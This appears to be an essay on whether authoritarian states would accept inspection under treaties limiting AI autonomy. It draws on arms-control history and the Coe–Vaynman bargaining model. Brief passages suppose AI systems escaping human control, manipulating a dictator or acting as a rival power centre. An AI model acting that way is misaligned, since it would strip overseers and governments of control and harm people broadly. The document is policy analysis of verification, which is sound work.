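# Authoritarian governments, intrusive inspection and the prospects for agreements to limit AI autonomy

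## What verification is and why the question arises for AI

A limit on AI autonomy is a rule on what an AI system may do, or how anyone may develop it, without human decision or supervision. For example, a rule could allow only a person to order a weapon to fire, or forbid a company from letting an AI system design and train its own successor unless a human approves each step. A state can impose such rules on its own companies and armed forces, and can agree with other states that all of them will do so. Each party to such an agreement wants to know whether the others are complying, which is an old problem in arms control.

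An authoritarian government, one whose citizens cannot vote it out, may want its AI to obey it and its rival's AI to be limited, yet still refuse inspection, even if it fully intends to comply with an agreement. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for about forty years before it let them in. The US-Chinese exchanges on AI in 2026 have made it a practical question whether China would accept inspection.

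States probably would not trust each other to keep an AI agreement without checking, for reasons given in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that careless development of some AI system would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, or would let the system escape control and do damage worldwide. A state that takes care on its own still faces the hazard from other states' systems, and it has also weakened its own AI industry. Baker and colleagues thought this worry was already affecting policy in 2025, when lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be backing away from their more ambitious proposals for regulating large-scale AI for fear of falling behind the other country.

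### The vocabulary of checking

*Verification* is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the nuclear material in a store and compare the result with what the government declared. Sixteen government experts, including American, Russian and Chinese officials, agreed on nearly the same wording in a report published by the United Nations (2007). They added that verification should produce evidence of a violation before the violation threatens the agreement's core purpose, and that the states themselves make the final judgment on compliance, even when an international body does the inspecting. Punishing or stopping a violator is a separate task, which Baker and colleagues call enforcement.

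Verifiers have to establish that a state's declaration is both true and complete. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the IAEA had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities when the discovery of Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme in 1991 showed that this approach could miss undeclared activity. South Africa, by contrast, gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and gave the agency access "any time, anywhere", so that inspectors could reconstruct the programme's whole history and satisfy themselves that nothing remained.

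Baker and colleagues divide the problem the same way for AI. They focus on *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A verifier would have to confirm that the declared uses of large amounts of compute obey the rules, and that nobody is running undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

States have several ways of collecting the evidence, which differ mostly in how much help the other side must give. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which require almost no help from the other side and no access to its sites. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on these alone to police the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where radiation sensors and satellites stood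 a good chance of detecting them. In most later treaties, the parties also promised not to hinder each other's monitoring, for instance by deliberately hiding things.

An *on-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place inside the inspected state. Under the American treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia on long-range missiles, a team could arrive at a declared base at short notice and count the missiles there to check them against the figures in the last exchange of data. The host knew which bases were on the list, but not which one the team would pick or when.

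In a *challenge inspection*, one party demands an inspection at short notice at a place of its own choosing, which need not be on the list. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of secret production can call for inspectors to visit any location on the other's territory, and the other has no right to refuse. The 2007 panel thought such inspections useful for deterring cheats, provided that the challenger knows where to look, the inspectors arrive before the host removes the evidence, and they have unimpeded access, including to samples, documents and staff. States routinely carry out challenge inspections under some agreements, but consider them so sensitive under others that they hardly ever use them.

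People who draft agreements on AI have borrowed from earlier arms control agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty against building AI far more capable than humans, takes its language on national technical means from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and draws on the older right to demand a challenge inspection. It would also have the United States and China each verify compliance through their own intelligence services, alongside a common technical body that would share everything it learned with both.

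For the government being inspected, *regime security* means the safety of the ruler and ruling group from coups, revolt and elite defection, as distinct from the safety of the country. Saddam Hussein, for example, divided the job of protecting his rule among several overlapping agencies and guards, with no body to coordinate them. Sheena Chestnut Greitens explains in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that rival agencies find it harder to mount a coup but are worse at gathering intelligence on the population.

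The distinction matters to arms control because a government may acquire weapons, or conceal things, for reasons largely unrelated to foreign armies. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist on chemical and biological weapons, objected that scholars had explained the spread of those weapons mainly by external threats. In an abstract in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), he cited Syria as a reminder that a government without political legitimacy may use such weapons for repression at home.

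### Wanting, promising and letting others check

A government that says it supports limits on AI may have any of at least three different attitudes.

A government that wants to control AI at home can act alone, by licensing models, supervising companies and deciding which tasks its army hands to machines. Foreigners do not need to know how it does this or how well the controls work.

A government may also promise another state that it will keep such control. Unlike the wish alone, a promise binds the government when breaking the rule looks attractive, and it gives the other state a grievance if the rule slips. States do make promises of this kind with little provision for checking. In the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to cut their strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. The treaty had no explicit verification provisions, though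 Mayhew and colleagues note that both states expected to go on using the measures of an earlier treaty. The 2007 expert panel also wrote that states may still consider going ahead with an agreement by other means if they conclude that they cannot verify it with confidence.

Letting the other state check the promise goes a step further and carries a different kind of risk, because the inspectors see inside the host's facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a path on which a government first audits the large data centres on its own territory, and perhaps sends inspectors to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. Only afterwards would an international agency try out its own audits and inspections. The two stages look technically similar, but a ruler could welcome the domestic audit as another way to control powerful companies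 and regard the international one as espionage.

So a government's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence that it wants its AI to be free of human control, and a speech in favour of human control is just as weak as evidence that it would let inspectors in.

### Why an autocrat might want AI under control

The hypothesis is that a ruler whose main threats come from inside the regime will want AI that stays under his control, because a capable system that acts on its own, or answers to someone else, could become a rival centre of power. In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, and that an autocrat who gives AI too much power could end up as its puppet. Harari thinks centralised states are more exposed, because an AI system that learned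 to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts, the state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one person. Greitens describes a similar problem with people, since a dictator relies on the security services as his last line of defence, but their ability to stage a coup also makes them a chief threat to his survival. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives a reason to think AI agents would be harder to control than secret police, which is that a regime can neither frighten them into obedience nor count on their loyalty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes systems that undermine human control through their own tendencies from systems that do so because a person designed or instructed them to. For a ruler, that person might be a general, a company founder or a foreign intelligence service. These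 arguments concern what rulers have reason to fear and do not establish what any particular ruler has concluded. A ruler might equally decide that AI is more obedient than anyone who has served him.

### The pessimistic argument

Someone can accept that hypothesis entirely and still expect authoritarian governments to turn down any agreement worth having. The argument has four premises.

1. **A limit on AI autonomy needs checking beyond national technical means.** A satellite may find a data centre, but Baker and colleagues stress how large a leap it is from locating the building to determining what the chips inside are doing. Testing the AI products that a company sells to the public would miss whatever an army or a laboratory keeps to itself. Intelligence agencies might learn more through spies and intercepted messages, and Baker and colleagues do count national intelligence among six possible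 layers of verification, but they rate its effectiveness as unclear and note that third parties would find its results hard to confirm. Closer technical monitoring, with devices in or around the chips, still needs a good deal of research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. They offer this as a ground for hope. For the pessimist it is where the trouble starts, because the substitute for a missing instrument is a foreigner in the building.

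2. **Such checks expose other secrets.** A data centre that trains advanced AI holds the weights of the models, which are the numbers that make up a trained system and which a thief can copy. It also holds the algorithms and the data of developers and users. Some of that work may be military and have no bearing on the agreement. The tension is familiar from other fields: Mayhew and colleagues find that much of the negotiation over nuclear verification has gone into reconciling the need for confidence with the need to protect sensitive information, and the 2007 panel asked for a balance between verification and legitimate security and commercial concerns. Evidence that reassures an opponent can also help him, so that even a state in full compliance has something to fear from a thorough inspection.

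3. **Closed regimes have more to lose from exposure.** Where parliament debates the defence budget and journalists write about the army's failures, an inspector finds out relatively little that a diligent reader could not. A government that publishes almost nothing has kept its weaknesses hidden along with its strengths, and one visit may reveal either. Regime security raises the stakes further, since inspectors who can go anywhere may come across the people and places that keep the ruler in power. One explanation of Iraq's obstruction of United Nations inspectors in the late 1990s is that Saddam Hussein was shielding the services that guarded him.

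4. **That loss outweighs what the limit is worth to them.** Here the difference between wanting control and agreeing to inspection does a lot of work. An autocrat who wants obedient AI can have it, so far as anyone can, by giving orders at home. The treaty adds nothing to that. What it offers is restraint on the other side, and the ruler must set the value of that restraint against the secrets he would give up to get it. According to this premise, the secrets are worth more.

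Therefore authoritarian governments will refuse the checks, and their rivals, unable to verify compliance, will have little reason to accept the limit either. This pessimistic argument does not depend on bad faith. A government that planned to cheat would have a separate reason to keep inspectors out, but the argument is about governments that would have complied.

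## Why being checked can endanger a state that complies

The pessimistic argument assumes that an honest government can have good reason to keep inspectors out. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer one in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which models bargaining between two rivals. Arming is expensive, and rivals could save the money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would have produced anyway. A state could also remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that such deals are rare because an inspector who comes for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base, or how weak the rest of the army is. They call this the *transparency-security trade-off*.

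### How the model works

State A monitors state B, which may arm. In each period, the two states divide something worth 1. Each values the next period at δ times the present one, where δ is below 1, so all the periods together are worth 1/(1 − δ).

In each period, A either starts a costly conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share. B opens or closes its territory to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone sees that B is newly armed, and B can demand more from then on. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, with probability τ<sub>c</sub> if B is closed and a higher probability τ<sub>o</sub> if B is open.

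Conflict here includes limited strikes, sanctions, a matching arms build-up and covert help for a coup, so the model covers threats to a ruler as well as to the country. W is what a state expects to get from conflict. Opening up to inspection never raises B's W and never lowers A's, because inspectors may recruit sources or identify targets.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed to protect its position in a future conflict, not to hide the arming, which A fully expects.

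A *closed deal* is an agreement that each side checks only by its own means, such as satellites and spies. B promises not to arm, and A offers B a better share in return. Such a deal is possible if and only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,(W_n^B-V_p^B)$$

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gap between being newly armed (worth W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup>) and being punished for cheating (worth V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup>), less the cost of the investment. On the left, S is the surplus, the total value that both sides keep if the deal survives rather than collapses. It is the most that A can offer B for good behaviour. B loses it if the investment succeeds, because the new arms are then visible, or if the investment fails and A detects it. A closed deal holds when B stands to lose at least as much from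 exposure as it would gain from trying to cheat.

States therefore tend to agree to limits on things they can observe from outside. American satellites could observe Soviet silos and submarines but not the missiles, so, as Coe and Vaynman recount, the strategic arms talks of the 1970s turned to limits on launchers.

An *open deal* is one in which the checked side cooperates with monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors. It has to meet two conditions. The *transparency requirement* is the inequality above with τ<sub>o</sub> in place of τ<sub>c</sub>, and with punishment values that allow for A striking while B is still open. The *security requirement* is

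$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

In words, A can walk away from the deal by using what the inspectors found and starting a conflict, which is worth W<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup>. B can walk away by expelling the inspectors and arming in plain view, which works with probability λ and otherwise leaves B with V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup>, its prospects without a deal. If these two options together are worth more than there is to divide, no offer can keep both states in the deal. (The 1 is the value of the current period, which is over before A can strike.)

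More access makes the transparency requirement easier to meet and the security requirement harder. If A learned nothing from access that would be useful in a conflict, some open deal would always be possible, however strongly B was tempted to cheat, and detection would never have to be certain. But when A learns a great deal, deterring B may take more monitoring than B can safely allow. B faces this problem even if it intends to comply, because A may break its promise not to exploit what it learns.

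### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. With δ at 0.95, there is 20 to divide. An investment in arms costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten, and A's own intelligence detects an attempt one time in ten. Conflict is worth 14 to A and 4 to B, or 16 to B once B is newly armed.

With these numbers, A and B fight if they have no deal. If A kept the peace, B would keep investing until it succeeded, and B values that prospect at about 9.8. A can get 14 by fighting, so a peaceful division would have to provide about 23.8 to satisfy both, but only about 19.3 remains after the cost of B's arming. Without a deal, A therefore gets 14 and B gets 4, and the surplus from avoiding that outcome is 2.

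No closed deal works, because B's temptation to cheat is larger than the loss it risks. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 12 = 1.04, while the risked loss is only 0.95 × 0.19 × 2 = 0.36, where 0.19 is the chance that the cheating is discovered.

Suppose that B opens up and that this moves s × (τ<sub>o</sub> − 0.1) of conflict value from B to A, where s measures how much the inspectors learn that would be useful in a fight.

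| s | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Open deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.497 | no limit | yes |
| 1 | 0.520 | no limit | yes |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.553 | barely |
| 5 | 0.650 | 0.281 | no |

At s = 5, a detection rate of 0.65 would raise A's value of conflict from 14 to 16.75. B can get about 5.1 by expelling the inspectors and arming. Keeping both in the deal would therefore take more than 21.8, but only 20 is available. At s = 1 and a detection rate of 0.52, A's value of conflict is 14.4 and B can get 5.1 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so about 19.5 is enough to keep both in. No open deal is possible once s exceeds about 2.02. The detection rate needed to deter B also rises slowly with s, because A must receive a larger share to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward B.

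At s = 5, B would keep an agreement with a detection rate of 0.65 if A could bind itself not to use what it learned. Because A cannot, B refuses the agreement. Nobody has measured s for a real inspection, so the model cannot predict which negotiations will fail.

Most agreements between rivals bind both sides. Coe and Vaynman extended the model so that both states can arm and monitor each other. They found that the states reach no deal if the trade-off is too severe for even one of them.

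### What makes the trade-off severe

The access inspectors need to achieve a given detection rate depends on what the agreement limits. They must visit more places and look more closely if the limited items are small, can be made quickly or moved around, or look like permitted civilian goods. How much they learn by accident depends on *co-located secrets*, sensitive information that is unrelated to the agreement but kept where inspectors would have to look.

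Coe and Vaynman compare two ways of stopping a nuclear weapons programme. Enforcing a ban on producing the explosive material means inspecting reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few in number and slow to produce it. Enforcing a ban on turning that material into bombs could mean inspecting many military bases, because the work is small-scale and quick, and a state can pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. They think the trade-off explains the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring at reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

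Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and by how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need to look closely when the two uses look alike, and a close look reveals more unrelated information when the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some separately for different periods, and compared the results with the history of negotiations.

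| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Inspection would expose too much, but intelligence or restricted visits may do: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Close inspection needed, and often acceptable: production of nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons |

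The American and Soviet governments discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement. By then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspection could in principle have settled whether a spacecraft was a weapon, but the United States, a democracy, was unwilling to expose its secrets. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the necessary disclosures could "create an unacceptable risk".

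Civilian and military production of nuclear material are just as hard to tell apart, yet many states have accepted international inspectors. Inspectors at a reactor learn little about a state's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider danger to national security. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

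Vaynman and Volpe dispute the earlier model's explanation of why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missile launchers in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, but by the end of the decade it was putting the missiles in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Satellites and rockets changed over the same few years, so this case cannot show which explanation is right.

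Their evidence is strongest for the dead zone, where they found almost no agreements. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing verification system. But only five of their 29 cases fall in the dead zone. For the 22 cases with one kind of obstacle but not the other, they predict "modest" prospects, which is compatible with both success and failure. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

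### Open and closed societies

According to the pessimistic argument, closed regimes have more to lose from exposure. Coe and Vaynman reach the same view by imagining two states that might accept the same inspections. In one, the press is free and the sites belong to private firms with no part in national security. In the other, the government controls the press, and the army owns the sites and protects the government against its own people. Inspectors in the second state might discover the quality of the state's other weapons, the true condition of its economy, corruption in the government, or discontent among its officers.

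This comparison is the main theoretical reason to expect authoritarian governments to resist inspection more than democracies do. In the model, outsiders can learn less about a closed society from a distance, so it has to open further before a rival can be confident that it is complying. Each step of opening also reveals more than it would in an open society.

But the two imaginary states differ in several ways, and only some of these differences are related to the type of regime. Authoritarian governments normally control the press, but any government may put a sensitive activity on a military base. A democracy that does so faces a severe trade-off there, while an autocracy that leaves the activity to civilian firms may face a milder one.

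### Britain's bare cupboard

The arms negotiations between the world wars are a useful test, because the most stubborn opponent of inspection was a parliamentary democracy.

The Washington Treaty of 1922 and the London Treaty of 1930 limited the great naval powers' large warships without providing for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could watch. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, saw "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. These were closed deals, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with restraining spending on big ships for more than a decade. However, Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, describes extensive cheating on the tonnage limits, with Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst case. The Admiralty had expected spies to miss small excesses and notice large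 ones.

Land and air forces were different because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers. The Allies knew inspection could deal with this, because they had closely supervised German disarmament after 1919, and British and French officials both thought the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspection in any general agreement.

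Britain resisted inspection. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The next year the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

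So Britain still had secrets worth protecting despite its free press. The danger ministers described also differed a little from the one in the model, in which the monitoring state uses what it learns against the state it inspects. France was pressing for inspection, and Britain had guaranteed French security against a German attack in the Treaty of Locarno of 1925. Inspectors would have shown the French that this guarantee was worth little. A government may therefore have as much reason to hide its weakness from countries that rely on it as from its enemies.

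The British position also changed more than this account suggests. In June 1933, *Exclusion of America*, a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, described the American delegate Norman Davis accepting the French plan for continuous supervision of armaments. That September, *Powers' Arms*, in the same archive, reported that Britain had accepted the French inspection proposals, including a trial period, and wanted a firm promise that France would disarm once the trial had succeeded. By 1935 a French official was complaining to American diplomats that the British had "repudiated inspection without a word of warning", according to a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. If the September report was right, British ministers were for a time willing to accept inspection in return for French disarmament, so they cannot have thought it intolerable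 under all conditions.

Richardson's *Problem of disarmament in British diplomacy, 1932-1934* offers a rival explanation for the failure. It argues that the obstacles were political rather than technical, and that the chief difficulty was reconciling French and German claims. Germany demanded equal rights, while France wanted Germany to remain militarily inferior. On this reading, the conference might well have failed even if Britain had been well armed. The cabinet papers show that the fear of exposure was real, but they cannot show that it was decisive.

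### Other reasons to refuse

Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single actor with one set of interests. In practice, a general may dread an inspection that would do the country no harm, because it would reveal waste or incompetence in his own service. Soviet leaders came to suspect their military of this before they accepted on-site inspection in 1987. Coe and Vaynman's reply about domestic politics concerns the state that demands inspection. American hawks and doves, they argue, disagreed about how likely Soviet cheating was and how much it would matter, but if monitoring had carried no risk to security, the two camps could have adopted whatever level satisfied the hawks. That seems right, but it leaves open whose secrets are at stake in the state that refuses. This matters for an authoritarian government because it may keep the secrets that protect the ruler in different buildings from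 those that protect the country.

Vaynman, one of the model's creators, has since given domestic politics a larger role. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that upheaval inside a rival state, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes agreements more likely. The other side may have been sure that the rival would cheat. Upheaval makes it less sure, so an agreement with intensive monitoring becomes worth the risk. If Vaynman is right, a government could refuse inspection one year and accept it a few years later, even though its sites and their secrets had hardly changed.

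A more awkward objection is that a government may invent the risk to justify a refusal it has already decided on, since fear of espionage is a respectable excuse. In the model, the severity of the trade-off depends on what officials believed, which historians learn largely from what officials said. Coe and Vaynman describe the trade-off over intermediate-range missiles as severe while the talks were failing and mild once they succeeded. Without separate evidence of how officials judged the risk, this comes close to inferring the cause from the result. Offers of inspection can be just as insincere. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse them.

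Opponents of an agreement can also use genuine technical doubt against it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions that made this easiest and argued that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty. The muffling effect was real, but physics could not determine how much risk was acceptable. Daley adds that a higher standard of proof requires more access, which gives the inspected state more to fear.

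Some governments also refuse inspection because they are cheating. When s is large, honest and dishonest states both turn inspectors away, so refusal alone does not show whether a state is cheating, though other evidence can help.

Internal papers are the best evidence. At the time of the decision, British ministers told one another in secret that the country's stocks were empty. The admission is credible because it was private and reflected badly on them. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with senior officials are valuable for the same reason. Unfortunately, such material usually comes to light long after a negotiating partner needed it.

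The pattern of refusal is visible sooner and can help show whether a government is cheating. A government protecting other secrets is likely to obstruct inspectors most where those secrets are, even at sites where nobody expects to find banned weapons, and to be fairly relaxed elsewhere. A cheat is likely to obstruct them wherever the banned work is going on. This test fails when the other secrets and the banned work are in the same building or guarded by the same agency.

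If a government's fear of inspection is genuine, its resistance should ease when relations with the monitoring state improve, or when a third party that can keep a secret takes over the inspections. In practice, few governments have much faith in third parties. The United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, which gave later governments a reason for suspicion whether or not they had anything to hide.

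A negotiator can also redesign the inspection so that it detects just as much cheating but reveals less about everything else. A government that was worried about its secrets should become more willing to accept, while one that was using them as a pretext will probably raise a new objection. Accepting doesn't prove good faith, however, because a government that is cheating will also agree to a new procedure once it has found a way around it.

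## Why the Soviet Union refused inspection, 1946 to 1985

The Soviet Union at first favoured inspection. In 1928 its diplomats proposed an arms reduction treaty that would have let international teams visit any country that others had good reason to suspect of cheating. Most Western governments rejected it, and the State Department had already told American delegates that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), in *Verification*, recount this early history with some pride. Both worked for the Soviet Foreign Ministry under Gorbachev, who had by then accepted foreign inspectors, so they had reason to criticise the refusals in between. They also set out the Soviet case for those refusals.

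### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines, and inspect countries for secret activity. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. The officials who drafted the plan had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted Moscow. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no state could veto in the Security Council.

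Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its mines and laboratories and give up its own weapons research while its rival remained the only nuclear power. If the plan broke down halfway, the Americans would still have their arsenal and would also know a good deal about Soviet industry. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet delegation complained that the plan made abolition of the bomb depend on a series of difficult and slow conditions.

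Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order by proposing a convention that would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, according to an American government chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, and the veto would stay. The Americans saw this as giving up their bombs for a promise while their army was shrinking and Soviet troops were in eastern Europe.

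That summer Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. His own side soon found this position hard to defend. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter in which the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. A fuller Soviet proposal in June 1947 combined international control of atomic materials with freedom for each country to do its own peaceful research.

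In August 1945, Stalin started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Kokeyev and Androsov acknowledge that Soviet diplomats wanted proposals that would let the Soviet Union catch up in atomic research if the Americans refused a ban. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The American plan was unequal, but Stalin would probably have turned down an equal one too.

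### Open Skies and the missile gap

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. Eisenhower hoped the plan, which became known as Open Skies, would make a surprise attack harder and so reduce fear on both sides, though it would not have limited any weapons.

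Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, answered Eisenhower at the buffet afterwards. The American diplomat Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, called the reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information the two intelligence services already had, and would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, who had commanded Soviet armies against Germany, that he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime.

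According to Kokeyev and Androsov, Soviet leaders saw little difference between the two situations because the United States had many times more atomic weapons, and knowing the accurate locations of Soviet forces would have helped it destroy them in a first strike. The exchange was also less equal than it looked. The American colonel Shearer (1985) pointed out in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* that the Soviet Union could already learn a great deal about American forces from congressional hearings and the trade press.

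Khrushchev offered a different kind of inspection in a Soviet plan of 10 May 1955, which would have put inspectors at places such as ports and airports to warn of an army gathering for an attack. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (Office of the Historian, 1955) records Eisenhower telling his advisers that he had offered to accept the Soviet plan if Khrushchev accepted his, and that Khrushchev had left without answering. Eisenhower repeated the offer in writing that October, again without success.

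Over the next few years secrecy also helped Khrushchev exaggerate his missile strength. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States and put the first satellite into orbit. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead. In September 1961 American intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles of that range. Inspectors could have revealed the exaggeration much earlier.

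Khrushchev came close to admitting that inspection would expose Soviet weakness in a conversation with the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, in July 1962. The United States had proposed dividing each country into zones and opening them to inspection gradually. If the two sides cut their weapons by 30 per cent, inspectors would see 30 per cent of the zones. Khrushchev objected that he had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect them all. He added that nobody could check a 30 per cent cut without knowing the total. In his report, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Thompson concluded that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness".

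By then the Americans had discovered most of that weakness for themselves. Thompson even suggested telling Khrushchev how good their intelligence was, hoping he would then see less point in secrecy. But Khrushchev disputed the claim that satellites had made secrecy obsolete. He said that he had seen photographs of airfields and factories, and that they did not show what the aircraft were for or what the factories made.

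Thompson also told him that secrecy worked against the Soviet Union, because American officers prepared for threats that might not exist. They had done so in response to the supposed missile gap. Hiding weakness may help a government avoid an attack but still provoke an arms race it cannot win.

Soviet leaders answered the charge that they opposed inspection by saying that full inspection should follow full disarmament. In 1959 Khrushchev proposed at the United Nations that all states disarm completely within four years. Inspectors could go anywhere once disarmament was complete, and until then the amount of inspection would depend on how far disarmament had gone. Kokeyev and Androsov defend the formula as a way to resolve a real contradiction, since a state that still has enemies cannot safely show them its bases. In Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who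 later defected, remembered it as a propaganda success that Western leaders recognised as a ploy. Both descriptions may be right. The offer committed Khrushchev to little, because hardly anyone expected general disarmament to happen.

### Three inspections or twenty

The negotiations on banning nuclear tests brought the two sides closer to agreeing on inspection than any others in this period. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They believed it could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Telling underground explosions from earthquakes was harder, because small ones produce similar tremors. In doubtful cases a team would have to inspect the site.

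The Soviet delegation at first wanted a veto over each inspection visit and a staff drawn mostly from the host country at the monitoring posts. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how Khrushchev gave way on the veto. In May 1959 he suggested to Eisenhower a fixed number of visits a year, which would not need anyone's vote. "No large number would be necessary", he wrote, since the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". A month later American officials were discussing 100 a year, and the head of their Atomic Energy Commission doubted that even this would be quite enough.

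The two sides later came much closer, but they never agreed on a figure.

| Date | Soviet offer, visits a year | American and British position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| Late 1961 | None, each side to use its own instruments | 12 to 20 |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| Early 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7, with Kennedy willing to consider 6 or 5 |
| July 1963 | None | Ready to settle for a partial ban |

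The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If six of these were secret tests and inspectors picked sites at random, 20 visits would give them about a 75 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, while three visits would give them about 17 per cent. Intelligence could improve on random choice, but the difference between the two offers still mattered.

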